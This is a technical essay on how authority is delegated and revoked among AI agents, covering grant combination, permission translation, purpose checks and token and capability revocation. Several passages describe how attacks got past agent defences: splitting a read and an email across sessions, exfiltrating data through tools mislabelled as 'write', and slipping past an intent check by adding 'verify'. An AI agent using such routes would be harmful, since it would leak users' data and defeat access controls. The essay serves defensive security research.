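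Some of this loss probably comes from coarse rules. The gateway records that the agent has read something, but not whether an email contains what it read. A ban on combining reading with external sending therefore blocks harmless emails too. A user who wants the agent to read a report and email it to a client can declare the task in advance, which lifts the ban on that combination. But the exemption lasts for the whole session, so an attacker might exploit it with a hidden instruction unless another check stops them.

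Muruaga also designed 23 attacks with full knowledge of the system. The only prohibited outcome that got through came from doing the read in one session and the email in another. The gateway keeps a separate history for each session, so the email session's history did not include the read. Outside testers might find other gaps.

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that checks what several agents produce together instead of the types of action they take. In controlled experiments, this reduced the rate at which prohibited results got through from 86.0% to zero without blocking authorised ones. The reviewer has to see the combined material, which may be difficult when the agents belong to different companies.

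PIC alone doesn't address combinations, because Alice's context can contain both (read, X) and the right to send email. With object capabilities, a designer can give the two references to separate programs and make sure no path connects them. That is safer than a list of prohibitions, but it rules out any task that needs to read and send in the same program.

### When two people's grants meet

Bob also works for Dave, who wants to back up his file V to Z. Dave can read Z as well as write to it, and Alice has no access to it. Bob now has two grants:

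- from Alice: (read, X), (write, Y)
- from Dave: (read, V), (write, Z)

A system could combine them in three ways.

| Method | What Bob may do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Union | All four operations in any job | Both backups work, but Bob can also copy X to Z, where Dave can read it |
| Intersection | Nothing, because the grants have no privilege in common | Neither backup works |
| Keeping them apart | Alice's two operations in her job, and Dave's two in his | Both backups work, and neither job can copy X to Z |

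Combining the grants causes the "patchwork problem" that Deville reports. Gallo's model keeps them separate, which is best for separate jobs, provided the system attributes each operation to the right job.

Intersecting permissions is better when two limits apply to the same job. If Alice lets Bob, a backup agent, read X and Y, but his company lets backup agents read only X, Bob should be able to read only X. This is why Muruaga's gateway intersects permissions at each hop.

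Neither method covers a task that Alice and Dave want done together. Suppose they ask Bob to combine X and V into a report and save it at Z, which requires (read, X), (read, V) and (write, Z). Neither person granted all three, and the intersection is empty. Bob needs a union, but only of these three privileges, and only after both people have agreed to this use. Alice's agreement matters even though Dave supplies the right to write, because the report will reveal some of her file to him.

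Shared budgets need similar care. If Alice and Dave each give a specialist $50, the specialist shouldn't be able to spend $100 on Alice's part of the work. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* argues that a child agent with budgets from two sources doesn't automatically own the total, and that the system must track whose budget is whose even when the tasks join.

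### What does "no more" mean in another service's terms?

Comparing two sets of privileges is easy if both services use the same names for the same operations. Otherwise, the comparison depends on translating one service's terms into the other's, and Gallo's rule limits the next context only to what that translation allows.

Suppose Alice grants Bob (write, Y), but Carol's storage provider can't grant access to a single file. It offers only an "editor" role for a whole folder. Y is in folder F, which also contains the payroll. The translations might go as follows:

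1. Bob's system translates (write, Y) into (edit, F), the closest role available.
2. The storage provider translates (edit, F) into the rights to write, delete and share every file in F.

Both steps satisfy the rule, but Carol can now delete the payroll. Each translator made a defensible choice, and neither compared the final rights with Alice's original grant. A more reliable test is to list the actions the translated rights permit on actual files and compare them with what Alice allowed.

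If the provider has no equivalent of (write, Y), the safest response is to refuse. Alternatively, a small program could hold the editor role and accept only requests to write to Y, like the write-only object Alice made in the object-capability version of the backup. Carol would get a reference to that program instead of the role.

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) makes the translation explicit in a system designed for US government agencies. A manifest lists the exact service calls that each permission allows, and a proxy blocks all others. For example, the permission "read_records" might allow only a call to the address for record queries. Patil warns that a wildcard covering everything under "records" may be too broad. If the provider later added an export function there, the wildcard would allow it without anyone's approval. Child manifests derive from the parent's, so the mistake could also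 pass down the chain.

A mistranslation also explains most of the attacks that got past Muruaga's gateway in Agent Security Bench. All 60 successful stealthy attacks used "DataExfiltrationTool" or "DataExportTool", which the benchmark's classifier had labelled as "write". If it had labelled them "send externally", the existing ban on reading and sending would have blocked the attacks.

### Cancelling a booking that did not exist

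The inclusion rule can also block an action that a task turns out to need. Deville reports an example from Gallo in which an agent books a rental car to match a flight. The flight then becomes unavailable, so the agent needs to cancel the car. Nobody could have granted the right to cancel that booking when Alice authorised the trip, because the booking didn't exist yet.

She could have granted "cancel any booking" at the start. The cancellation would then satisfy inclusion, but the agent could also cancel her hotel or a car for a different trip.

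Deville suggests that the rental company issue a new right when the agent books the car. The right covers only cancelling booking CAR-123, works only for the agent that made the booking, and lasts until pickup. The agent's authority therefore grows during the task to include something Alice never specifically granted. This doesn't break the rule about delegation, which limits what an agent receives from one delegator but doesn't stop someone else from giving it more. Here the new right comes from the rental company, which can already cancel its own bookings.

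This is normal in an object-capability system, where the company can create an object for the booking and send the agent a reference to it. *L3M* also has to allow for authority outside the first grant, because a child can receive references that belong to its parent but don't appear in the parent's stored grant. So the simple claim that all descendants stay within the first grant is false one level down.

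PIC fixes Alice's context at the start, so the new right can't simply be added to her lineage later. She could instead include a privilege in that context defined by a rule, such as "cancel bookings made for this trip". A translation could turn this into (cancel, CAR-123) once the booking exists. The rental company would then have to know which bookings belong to which trip, but the agent would have no power over bookings made for other trips.

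If the right is tied to the agent that made the booking, nobody can use it if that agent has stopped running by the time the flight changes. Deville notes that some agents exist for only about 15 minutes. The right would be more useful if it belonged to the trip, or if the booking agent could pass it to whichever agent took over.

The agent could also ask Alice. She can consider the cancellation fee and whether another flight is available, but she may not answer in time. Frequent questions also cause "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them. Deville estimates that a company of 100 people might run 3,000 agent instances a day. If each asked one question, every employee would receive 30 a day.

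In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest giving agents standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, agents would get permissions only when needed and only for the immediate task, with human approval where appropriate. By that standard, the rental company could automatically issue the right to cancel if cancellation is free, but the agent should ask Alice if she would lose a large deposit.

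### Within scope, but for the wrong purpose

An agent can use exactly the authority it received and still do something the user never wanted. Suppose a benefits office lets an agent query applicants' records to check whether they are eligible. The agent asks a subagent to study the records, and the subagent uses them to build demographic profiles. The subagent makes the same permitted queries, so comparing its privileges with the agent's would not reveal that the purpose has changed.

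Tomašev and colleagues expect this problem to get worse in long chains. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without question. If each agent accepts any request that doesn't break an obvious rule, small misunderstandings can accumulate as the task passes down the chain. They propose that agents stop and question requests that are technically allowed but ambiguous in context.

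Patil tries to check the purpose outside the agents. Before SentinelAgent issues a token for a subtask, it compares the description of the subtask with the user's original request:

1. A keyword filter rejects descriptions with suspicious words, such as "exfiltrate".
2. A language model trained to compare statements judges whether the subtask contradicts the original goal.
3. If the model finds a contradiction, the system ignores it when the description contains a word such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious words.

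The third step exists because the model often mistakes a change of topic for a contradiction. But it also gives attackers an easy way through, since they can add "verify" and avoid the words on the list. Patil's measurements show how much the check depends on the wording and the training data:

| Measurement of the intent check | Result |
|---|---|
| Malicious subtasks detected with the off-the-shelf model | 1.7% |
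| Malicious subtasks detected after training on 190 government examples | 88.3% in cross-validation |
| Harmless subtasks flagged by the trained model, before the third step | 12.3% |
| Malicious subtasks detected after careful rewording | 13%, or 3 of 23 |

SentinelAgent as a whole did much better on Patil's benchmark, blocking all 150 attacks and allowing all 366 harmless scenarios. But it got the same result without the intent check, because the manifest and a separate check on output type were enough to block every attack. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that the intent check stops attacks the other checks miss, although it can stop some attacks earlier. Patil acknowledges writing both the defence and the benchmark, and designing each type of attack so that at least one check could catch it.

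Better training may not solve the problem. Patil gives eight descriptions that could be either harmless or malicious. For example, "Assess applicant records for potential program ineligibility" could describe an ordinary review or an attempt to find excuses for discrimination. No classifier can distinguish the two from the wording alone. The output check doesn't distinguish them either, because it examines the type of result, not the reasoning behind it.

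Muruaga's gateway checks purpose more narrowly, by comparing each action's type and resource with those declared for the task. This stops an agent from changing a password while it pays a bill, but it didn't stop all attacks that used the same type of action as the task. These made up 14 of the 18 attacks that succeeded in AgentDojo, and 12 of the 14 created an unwanted calendar event. The problem can also arise without an attacker. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a case among competing agents in which a delegation monitor missed harm done through an authorised action.

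Tomašev and colleagues also propose "meta-permissions" that control which of its rights an agent may pass on. Their reason is that an agent can be competent to do a task without being competent to judge who else should do it. For example, Bob's agent might be allowed to write to Y itself but need approval from an external verifier before giving that right to Carol. SPKI's delegation bit is a simple version, since it controls only whether the holder may delegate.

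A verifier could question why a benefits agent would share medical records with a marketing service, even if the agent is allowed to read them. The verifier would probably be less useful when the recipient is suitable but the agent misdescribes the task, because it would be relying on the same ambiguous text as SentinelAgent. Tomašev and colleagues don't report any tests of the idea. Verification also adds an approval at each delegation, and if the verifier passes difficult cases to people, prompt fatigue returns.

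## What happens down the chain when authority is withdrawn?

Suppose Alice gives Bob the privilege (write, Y), and he passes it to Carol, whom Alice has never heard of. At 9:30, Alice dismisses Bob while Carol's service is halfway through copying X to Y. The models differ on whether Carol loses her right when Bob loses his, how soon her writes start to fail, and who has to learn of the dismissal before the writes fail. Rules about narrowing authority don't settle these questions, because Carol never had more authority than Bob and he gave her the right legitimately.

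### Revoking a grant as if nobody had made it

Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, set out the rules for granting and revoking access in System R, a database IBM was developing. Whoever creates a table has every right over it and can grant those rights to others, with or without permission to pass them on. Users can revoke only the grants they made themselves.

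Revoking a grant must leave the database in the state it would have reached if nobody had ever made that grant, so any later grants that depended on it must be revoked too. Suppose Alice created table Y and has also let Dave write to it. Every grant below includes the option to pass the right on.

| Time | Grant of (write, Y) | After Alice revokes Bob's grant at 9:30 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Alice to Bob | gone |
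| 9:05 | Alice to Dave | stays |
| 9:10 | Bob to Carol | gone |
| 9:15 | Carol to Erin | gone |
| 9:20 | Dave to Carol | stays |
| 9:25 | Carol to Frank | stays |

The algorithm works through the grants as follows:

1. It deletes Alice's grant to Bob.
2. It looks for the earliest remaining grant that gives Bob the right and lets him pass it on. It finds none, so nothing supports the grants Bob made.
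3. It deletes Bob's grant to Carol and repeats the search for her. Her earliest remaining grant is Dave's, from 9:20.
4. It deletes every grant Carol made before 9:20, which removes Erin's. Frank's grant stays because Carol already had the right from Dave when she made it.

Carol therefore keeps the right to write to Y. Erin loses hers because, without Alice's grant to Bob, Carol would have had no such right to give her at 9:15. Carol could grant it to Erin again a minute after the revocation.

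The timestamps also prevent collusion. In the same example without Dave, Carol could grant the right back to Bob at 9:12. A simpler algorithm would leave both grants in place, because Bob still has one from Carol and Carol still has one from Bob. With timestamps, Bob's remaining grant is later than the one he made to Carol, so it can't support hers, and both are removed.

The original algorithm could remove too much, however, because it kept only the earlier of two identical grants from the same person. Suppose Carol's only source is Bob, who grants her the right at 9:10. Dave grants Bob the right at 9:18, and Bob repeats his grant to Carol at 9:22. When Alice revokes her earlier grant to Bob, the database has a record of only his 9:10 grant to Carol. That grant predates Dave's grant to Bob, so Carol loses the right. Under System R's rule she should keep it, because Bob's second grant to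 her would have been valid without Alice. Ronald Fagin corrected the mechanism in 1978 by letting the database record repeated grants separately, and proved the new version correct.

A user who loses every grant may still be able to finish a task already under way. A transaction is a group of commands that the database treats as a unit. System R works out a user's rights to a table once per transaction, so later revocations have no effect until the transaction ends. Carol can finish her copy if it is a single transaction, but if she writes each block in a separate transaction, the next one after the revocation fails and leaves Y half new and half old. Nobody has to notify her, because the database holds all the grants and makes every check. A central store of delegations works the same way, except that copies such as Zanzibar's are updated after a delay.

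If both Alice and Dave gave Bob the right before he granted it to Carol, Carol keeps it when Alice revokes her grant to Bob. Griffiths and Wade point out that Alice can't predict this, since she can't inspect Bob's other grants. They suggest optional labels for grants. If Alice's grant to Bob and his grant to Carol are both labelled "backup", revoking the first removes the second unless Dave's grant to Bob also has that label. A label would not affect a separate grant from Dave to Carol, so Carol could still use Dave's permission to finish Alice's backup.

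### Choosing how far a revocation reaches

Cascading revocation isn't always what people want. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini write that it makes sense to delete the permissions granted by a user who has abused his rights, but that those granted by an employee who moves to another job in the company should stay in place. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997) added non-cascading revocation to the System R model in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*.

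In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified revocation by three properties with two settings each, which gives eight combinations. In Alice's case, the settings would work like this:

| Property | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | local | Bob loses the right, but Carol keeps what he gave her |
| Propagation | global | Bob's grants to others go too |
| Dominance | weak | Bob keeps the right if he also has it from Dave |
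| Dominance | strong | Bob loses Dave's grant as well, because Dave's own right came from Alice |
| Resilience | delete | Dave can grant Bob the right again tomorrow |
| Resilience | negative | A ban on Bob overrides new grants until Alice lifts it |

If Bob's contract has ended, Alice might choose a local, weak deletion so that Carol can finish. If she has caught him selling her files, she would want a strong, global ban.

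Cramer and Casini show that some combinations have undesirable effects. Suppose Alice has granted the right directly to both Bob and Carol, and then makes a strong global deletion of Bob's rights. Carol keeps her right unless Bob has already made a redundant grant to her, in which case the deletion also removes the right she got from Alice. A resentful Bob who expected to lose his rights could make that grant deliberately so that Carol would lose hers too.

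Strong deletions also leave no record, so if Alice lets Dave make them and he turns out to be malicious, revoking that power doesn't restore the grants he deleted. Cramer and Casini therefore record strong revocations as negative entries, which the system can deactivate if the revoker loses the right to make them. They exclude weak bans as contradictory, because a weak revocation has to leave other people's grants in place and a lasting ban overrides them.

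### Cutting off a capability

With capabilities, Alice can prepare for a dismissal by giving Bob one of Redell's forwarders instead of a direct reference to Y. Bob can do the same for Carol, so that her writes pass through two forwarders:

Carol → Bob's forwarder → Alice's forwarder → Y

If Alice switches off her forwarder at 9:30, it blocks Carol's next write. Alice doesn't need to know that Carol exists, and nobody has to find or delete the references that Bob handed out. Bob can also switch off his own forwarder, which stops Carol but leaves him with access.

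Griffiths and Wade describe Redell's scheme as a tree, in which every copy of a capability comes from exactly one earlier copy and revocation removes everything below the revoker. In effect, every grant has a label. If Bob has separate forwarders from Alice and Dave, the one he passes to Carol determines whose revocation affects her. If he passes on both, she can still reach Y through Dave's forwarder after Alice's stops working.

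The forwarders have to be running whenever Carol writes. If Alice kept hers on a laptop, closing the lid would interrupt the backup, so the server that stores Y is a better place for it. A write that has passed the forwarder by 9:30 will still arrive. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes this race between a request and a revocation as unavoidable, but putting the forwarder next to Y makes the race very short.

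### How long can a revoked token keep working?

A signed token has no forwarder to switch off, unless its conditions require someone's confirmation. A server can refuse the token if it has expired, if it is on a list of revoked tokens, or if the issuer no longer confirms it. How long Carol can keep using the token depends on which of these the server checks and on any delay before the withdrawal reaches the server.

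Suppose Bob's token lasts 60 minutes. He exchanges it for one that Carol's service can use for 15 minutes, and her service exchanges that for a 10-minute token for the file server. The file server also caches each approval for 2 minutes. In the worst case, Alice dismisses Bob just after a token is issued.

| Rule | Longest time that writes can continue |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks for revocation, and each new token gets its full lifetime | 60 + 15 + 10 + 2 = 87 minutes |
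| Nobody checks for revocation, but no token outlasts the one it came from | 60 + 2 = 62 minutes |
| Issuers check Alice's delegation at every exchange | 10 + 2 = 12 minutes |
| The file server also checks a revocation list that it updates every 5 minutes | 5 + 2 = 7 minutes |
| The file server checks with the issuer before each write and remembers nothing | only writes already under way |

The 87 minutes come from Bob exchanging his token just before it expires and Carol's service doing the same. SPKI and AgentCap prevent this because a delegate's permission can't last longer than the delegator's. Checks at each exchange shorten the time more, since only the last, shortest-lived token still works after the dismissal. AgentCap goes further and checks the whole chain for revocations at every call.

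Minutes are a poor measure of the possible damage if agents work quickly. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest setting a budget in operations, calculated by multiplying the rate of work by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delay before a revocation arrives. If Carol's service makes 20 writes a second, it could make 14,400 in 12 minutes and 104,400 in 87. A clerk filing one document a minute would file 12 in the shorter window.

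A permission can expire without anyone being notified, but a revocation list is useful only to servers that receive it. *Efficient Fault-Tolerant Certificate Revocation* (Lincoln, Wright and Millen, 2000) proposes networks whose participants agree to forward revocations to one another. Redundant routes ensure that every working participant receives each revocation even if up to k − 1 others have failed, so with k = 3, any two could be down. This guarantee doesn't help Alice if Carol's storage provider never joined the network.

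### A shared agent with two delegators

Lists and expiry dates deal with individual tokens, but Alice's decision concerns her relationship with Bob. *VERA* proposes a way to revoke such a relationship in a network of AI agents run by several organisations. Each delegation is a signed edge in a graph whose roots are trusted starting points. An agent has authority as long as at least one path of valid delegations leads from a root to it.

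Let G be the graph, e the delegation that somebody withdraws, and reach(G) the set of agents that a path from a root can reach. The agents that should lose authority are then:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

This is the set of agents for which every path from a root included e. In the System R example, with Alice as the root, withdrawing her delegation to Bob removes only Bob, because Carol still has a path through Dave.

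Erin also keeps her right under this rule, although System R removes it. The path from Alice through Dave and Carol to Erin is intact, and *VERA* doesn't compare the dates of the delegations. System R reconstructs what would have happened without Alice's grant, while *VERA* checks only which delegations are valid now. For running agents, *VERA*'s rule seems more practical because Carol could restore Erin's access immediately anyway.

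Simpler methods revoke too many agents or too few. Revoking Bob and everyone below him would cut off Carol, even though Dave also delegated authority to her. Revoking only agents in Alice's own organisation could miss agents elsewhere whose authority came entirely from Bob.

A system can also make mistakes by handling simultaneous revocations separately. If Alice dismisses both Bob and Dave, applying the rule to each dismissal alone removes Bob and Dave but leaves Carol, because each calculation still includes the other path to her. The system has to remove both edges before looking for paths. In 39,991 sets of revocations on random graphs, combining separate results missed at least one agent who should have been removed in 21.25% of cases, averaged across graphs.

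Each agent's organisation signs a list of the delegations the agent has accepted, so a server doesn't have to rely on a central register for these calculations. Nobody can then make Carol appear disconnected by hiding the delegation Dave gave her. The server also receives a signed list of all agents with authority, and checks that the revocation marks each of them as either losing or keeping it.

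Liu and colleagues tested this with LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which produced 2,000 signed delegation decisions. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had several delegators. They then withdrew 1,960 delegations one at a time:

| Method | Exactly the right agents lost authority | Main error |
|---|---|---|
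| *VERA*'s rule | 100% | none |
| Revoke the delegate and everyone below | 35.7% | Cut off all 320 shared agents that had another valid delegation |
| Revoke only within one organisation | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed into another organisation |

Liu and colleagues used the rule to define the correct answer, so its perfect score doesn't show that the rule is right. The useful result is how often the alternatives differ from it, though the researchers designed the workflows themselves. The problem also occurs outside their own examples. They examined 28 third-party LangGraph applications. Most of the resulting graphs contained cycles, which the method can't handle directly, but in the 18 that didn't, revoking everyone below was wrong for 54.9% of the delegations.

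The proofs are practical but large. For 2,000 agents, a server took about 0.46 seconds to check a proof, which was more than two thirds the size of the full graph. The server runs this check when it receives a revocation, not at every tool call. Liu and colleagues don't specify how quickly revocations arrive. Their rule also doesn't fit tasks that require several people's approval, where losing one delegator should be enough to stop the agent.

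*VERA* has the same difficulty as System R with Alice's backup. Carol keeps her authority over Y because of Dave, which protects her work for him but also lets her finish the job that Alice wanted to stop. Something other than the rule has to determine which job each write belongs to.

### Does an unbroken chain settle the matter?

PIC provides the missing link if the system attributes each write correctly. Alice's job and Dave's job have separate lineages, so stopping one need not affect the other. But an unbroken chain back to Alice shows only that she once asked for the copy. Gallo describes revocation as a fact about the whole system that a local check can miss, and leaves open whether it should block only future transitions, invalidate outstanding continuations or cancel the lineage entirely.

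The first two options overlap, since picking up a continuation is itself a transition. One way to separate them is to let handoffs Bob has already made go ahead under the first option but not the second. Suppose he has used PIC-X's branching to divide X into three parts. At 9:30, Carol's service is halfway through the first part, the second is waiting in her queue, and Bob hasn't sent the third.

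| Effect of revocation | First part | Second part | Third part | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks new handoffs | finishes | runs | never starts | The platform that runs Bob's agent |
| Also cancels waiting continuations | finishes | never starts | never starts | Every platform that might pick up a part |
| Ends the whole lineage | stops halfway | never starts | never starts | Those platforms and the server that stores Y |

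All three leave Y incomplete. If Y held yesterday's backup, Alice may now have no usable backup. If she is dismissing Bob over his prices, she would probably prefer to let the job finish. If she suspects him of stealing data, she would accept a damaged file to stop him sooner. We can use continuity to identify the steps of her job, but not to determine which outcome she wants.

A careful design would write the new copy next to the old one and replace Y only at the end, so that an early cancellation leaves yesterday's backup intact. If the copy goes directly into Y, a cancellation partway through can leave Y in need of repair, and ending the lineage removes the permission to repair it. Because PIC's contexts never grow, Alice would have to include a narrow right such as (restore, Y) in her original request, and the cancellation would have to leave that right in place.

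PIC-X version 0.2.3 implements none of the three options. Its underlying library has a place for a revocation check, but PIC-X leaves it empty, and Gallo treats revocation as a separate mechanism that will need its own records and its own rules for outages. For now, the only way to stop Alice's job before it expires is to withdraw the realm's signing key. That would also stop every other unfinished job whose latest checkpoint the key had signed.

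### What has already happened

After Carol loses the right to read X, her service's memory still holds what she has already read. System R treats a revoked grant as if it had never been made, but this rule applies to the records of who has which rights, not to the data. The rule also covers views, which show a table's current contents. If Bob defines a view of Alice's table and then loses his rights to the table, the database deletes the view and any grants of it. Ordinary copies survive, and Griffiths and Wade state that they don't try to stop authorised users from copying data for others.

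*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes similar leftovers in agents' work. A delegate can carry on after its parent agent has changed the plan, a stored result can remain after access to its source has ended, and a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome nobody knows. Carol could also face an unknown outcome if she sends the final block just before 9:30 and gets no reply. The server will refuse a retry, so she can't tell whether Y is complete. A separate right to check the status of her own writes would solve this without letting her change anything.

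Some effects can't be reversed. If Carol's service has emailed X to a stranger or spent Alice's money, revocation only prevents the next email or payment. The acceptable delay therefore depends on the action. Twelve minutes may be harmless for a temporary file but far too long for a bank transfer, so each transfer justifies a fresh check.

### When Alice can no longer decide

Every method so far requires somebody to decide that Bob should stop, but Alice may die, lose the mental capacity to make decisions, or be out of reach.

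The law of agency, which governs people and companies that act for others, has rules for the first two cases. In common-law countries, a principal's death generally ends the agent's authority automatically. Traditionally, this happened even if the agent hadn't heard about the death, but under a newer American approach the authority lasts until the agent has notice. Loss of capacity generally ends authority too, unless the principal has signed a durable power of attorney, which lasts through incapacity but ends at death. The details vary by place, and the rules apply to Bob's company, not its software.

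The traditional rule is a strict version of the relationship picture because authority ends with the relationship, even if nobody knows. A server can't implement this rule because it can act only on information it has. The rule based on notice is closer to what a computer can do, but it leaves an exposure window much like the one for a revoked token.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation wants servers to consider "subject agency state", meaning whether the person behind a delegation can still authorise, redirect, revoke or validate an action when it happens. Ordinary revocation works well for distinct events, such as an employee leaving a company. But a gradual loss of capacity may have no clear date, and the person affected may be unable to revoke anything. The foundation also describes "ghost execution", in which valid credentials keep authorising actions after their purpose has ended.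 For example, Bob's nightly backups could continue for years after Alice's death.

The proposal identifies a real gap, but the check would be hard to build. A server could consult a register of deaths or a court's finding of incapacity. It would have much more trouble telling a confused Alice from one who is asleep or on a long flight. Asking her to confirm each action would bring back prompt fatigue, which the foundation warns about. The check could also reveal her medical condition to companies that store her files, and an attacker who blocked her phone might be able to stop all her agents.

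There is also a good reason for some authority to continue without her, since people often delegate a task because they won't be paying attention to it. If Alice is in a coma, she still needs her rent paid and her files backed up, and an agent that stopped when she no longer responded would harm her. The foundation accepts that a system may keep going when it can't verify authority in emergencies, in safety-critical systems, or where stopping would do more harm than continuing, as long as the designers explicitly justify the exception.

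Its test for how long a grant should last is whether the reasons for it still hold, with an expiry date as a practical safeguard. By that test, Alice's backup should keep running while she is in hospital. An agent that trades her shares probably shouldn't, since it may need decisions from her when the market changes. After her death, even the backup should continue only if the people responsible for her estate want it to.

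Alice can make many of these choices in advance. For each right, she could state what happens if she doesn't respond for, say, 30 days, and name someone who can decide in her place. With object capabilities, she could give her sister a reference that only switches off Bob's forwarder. Her sister could then dismiss Bob without being able to read X or write to Y.
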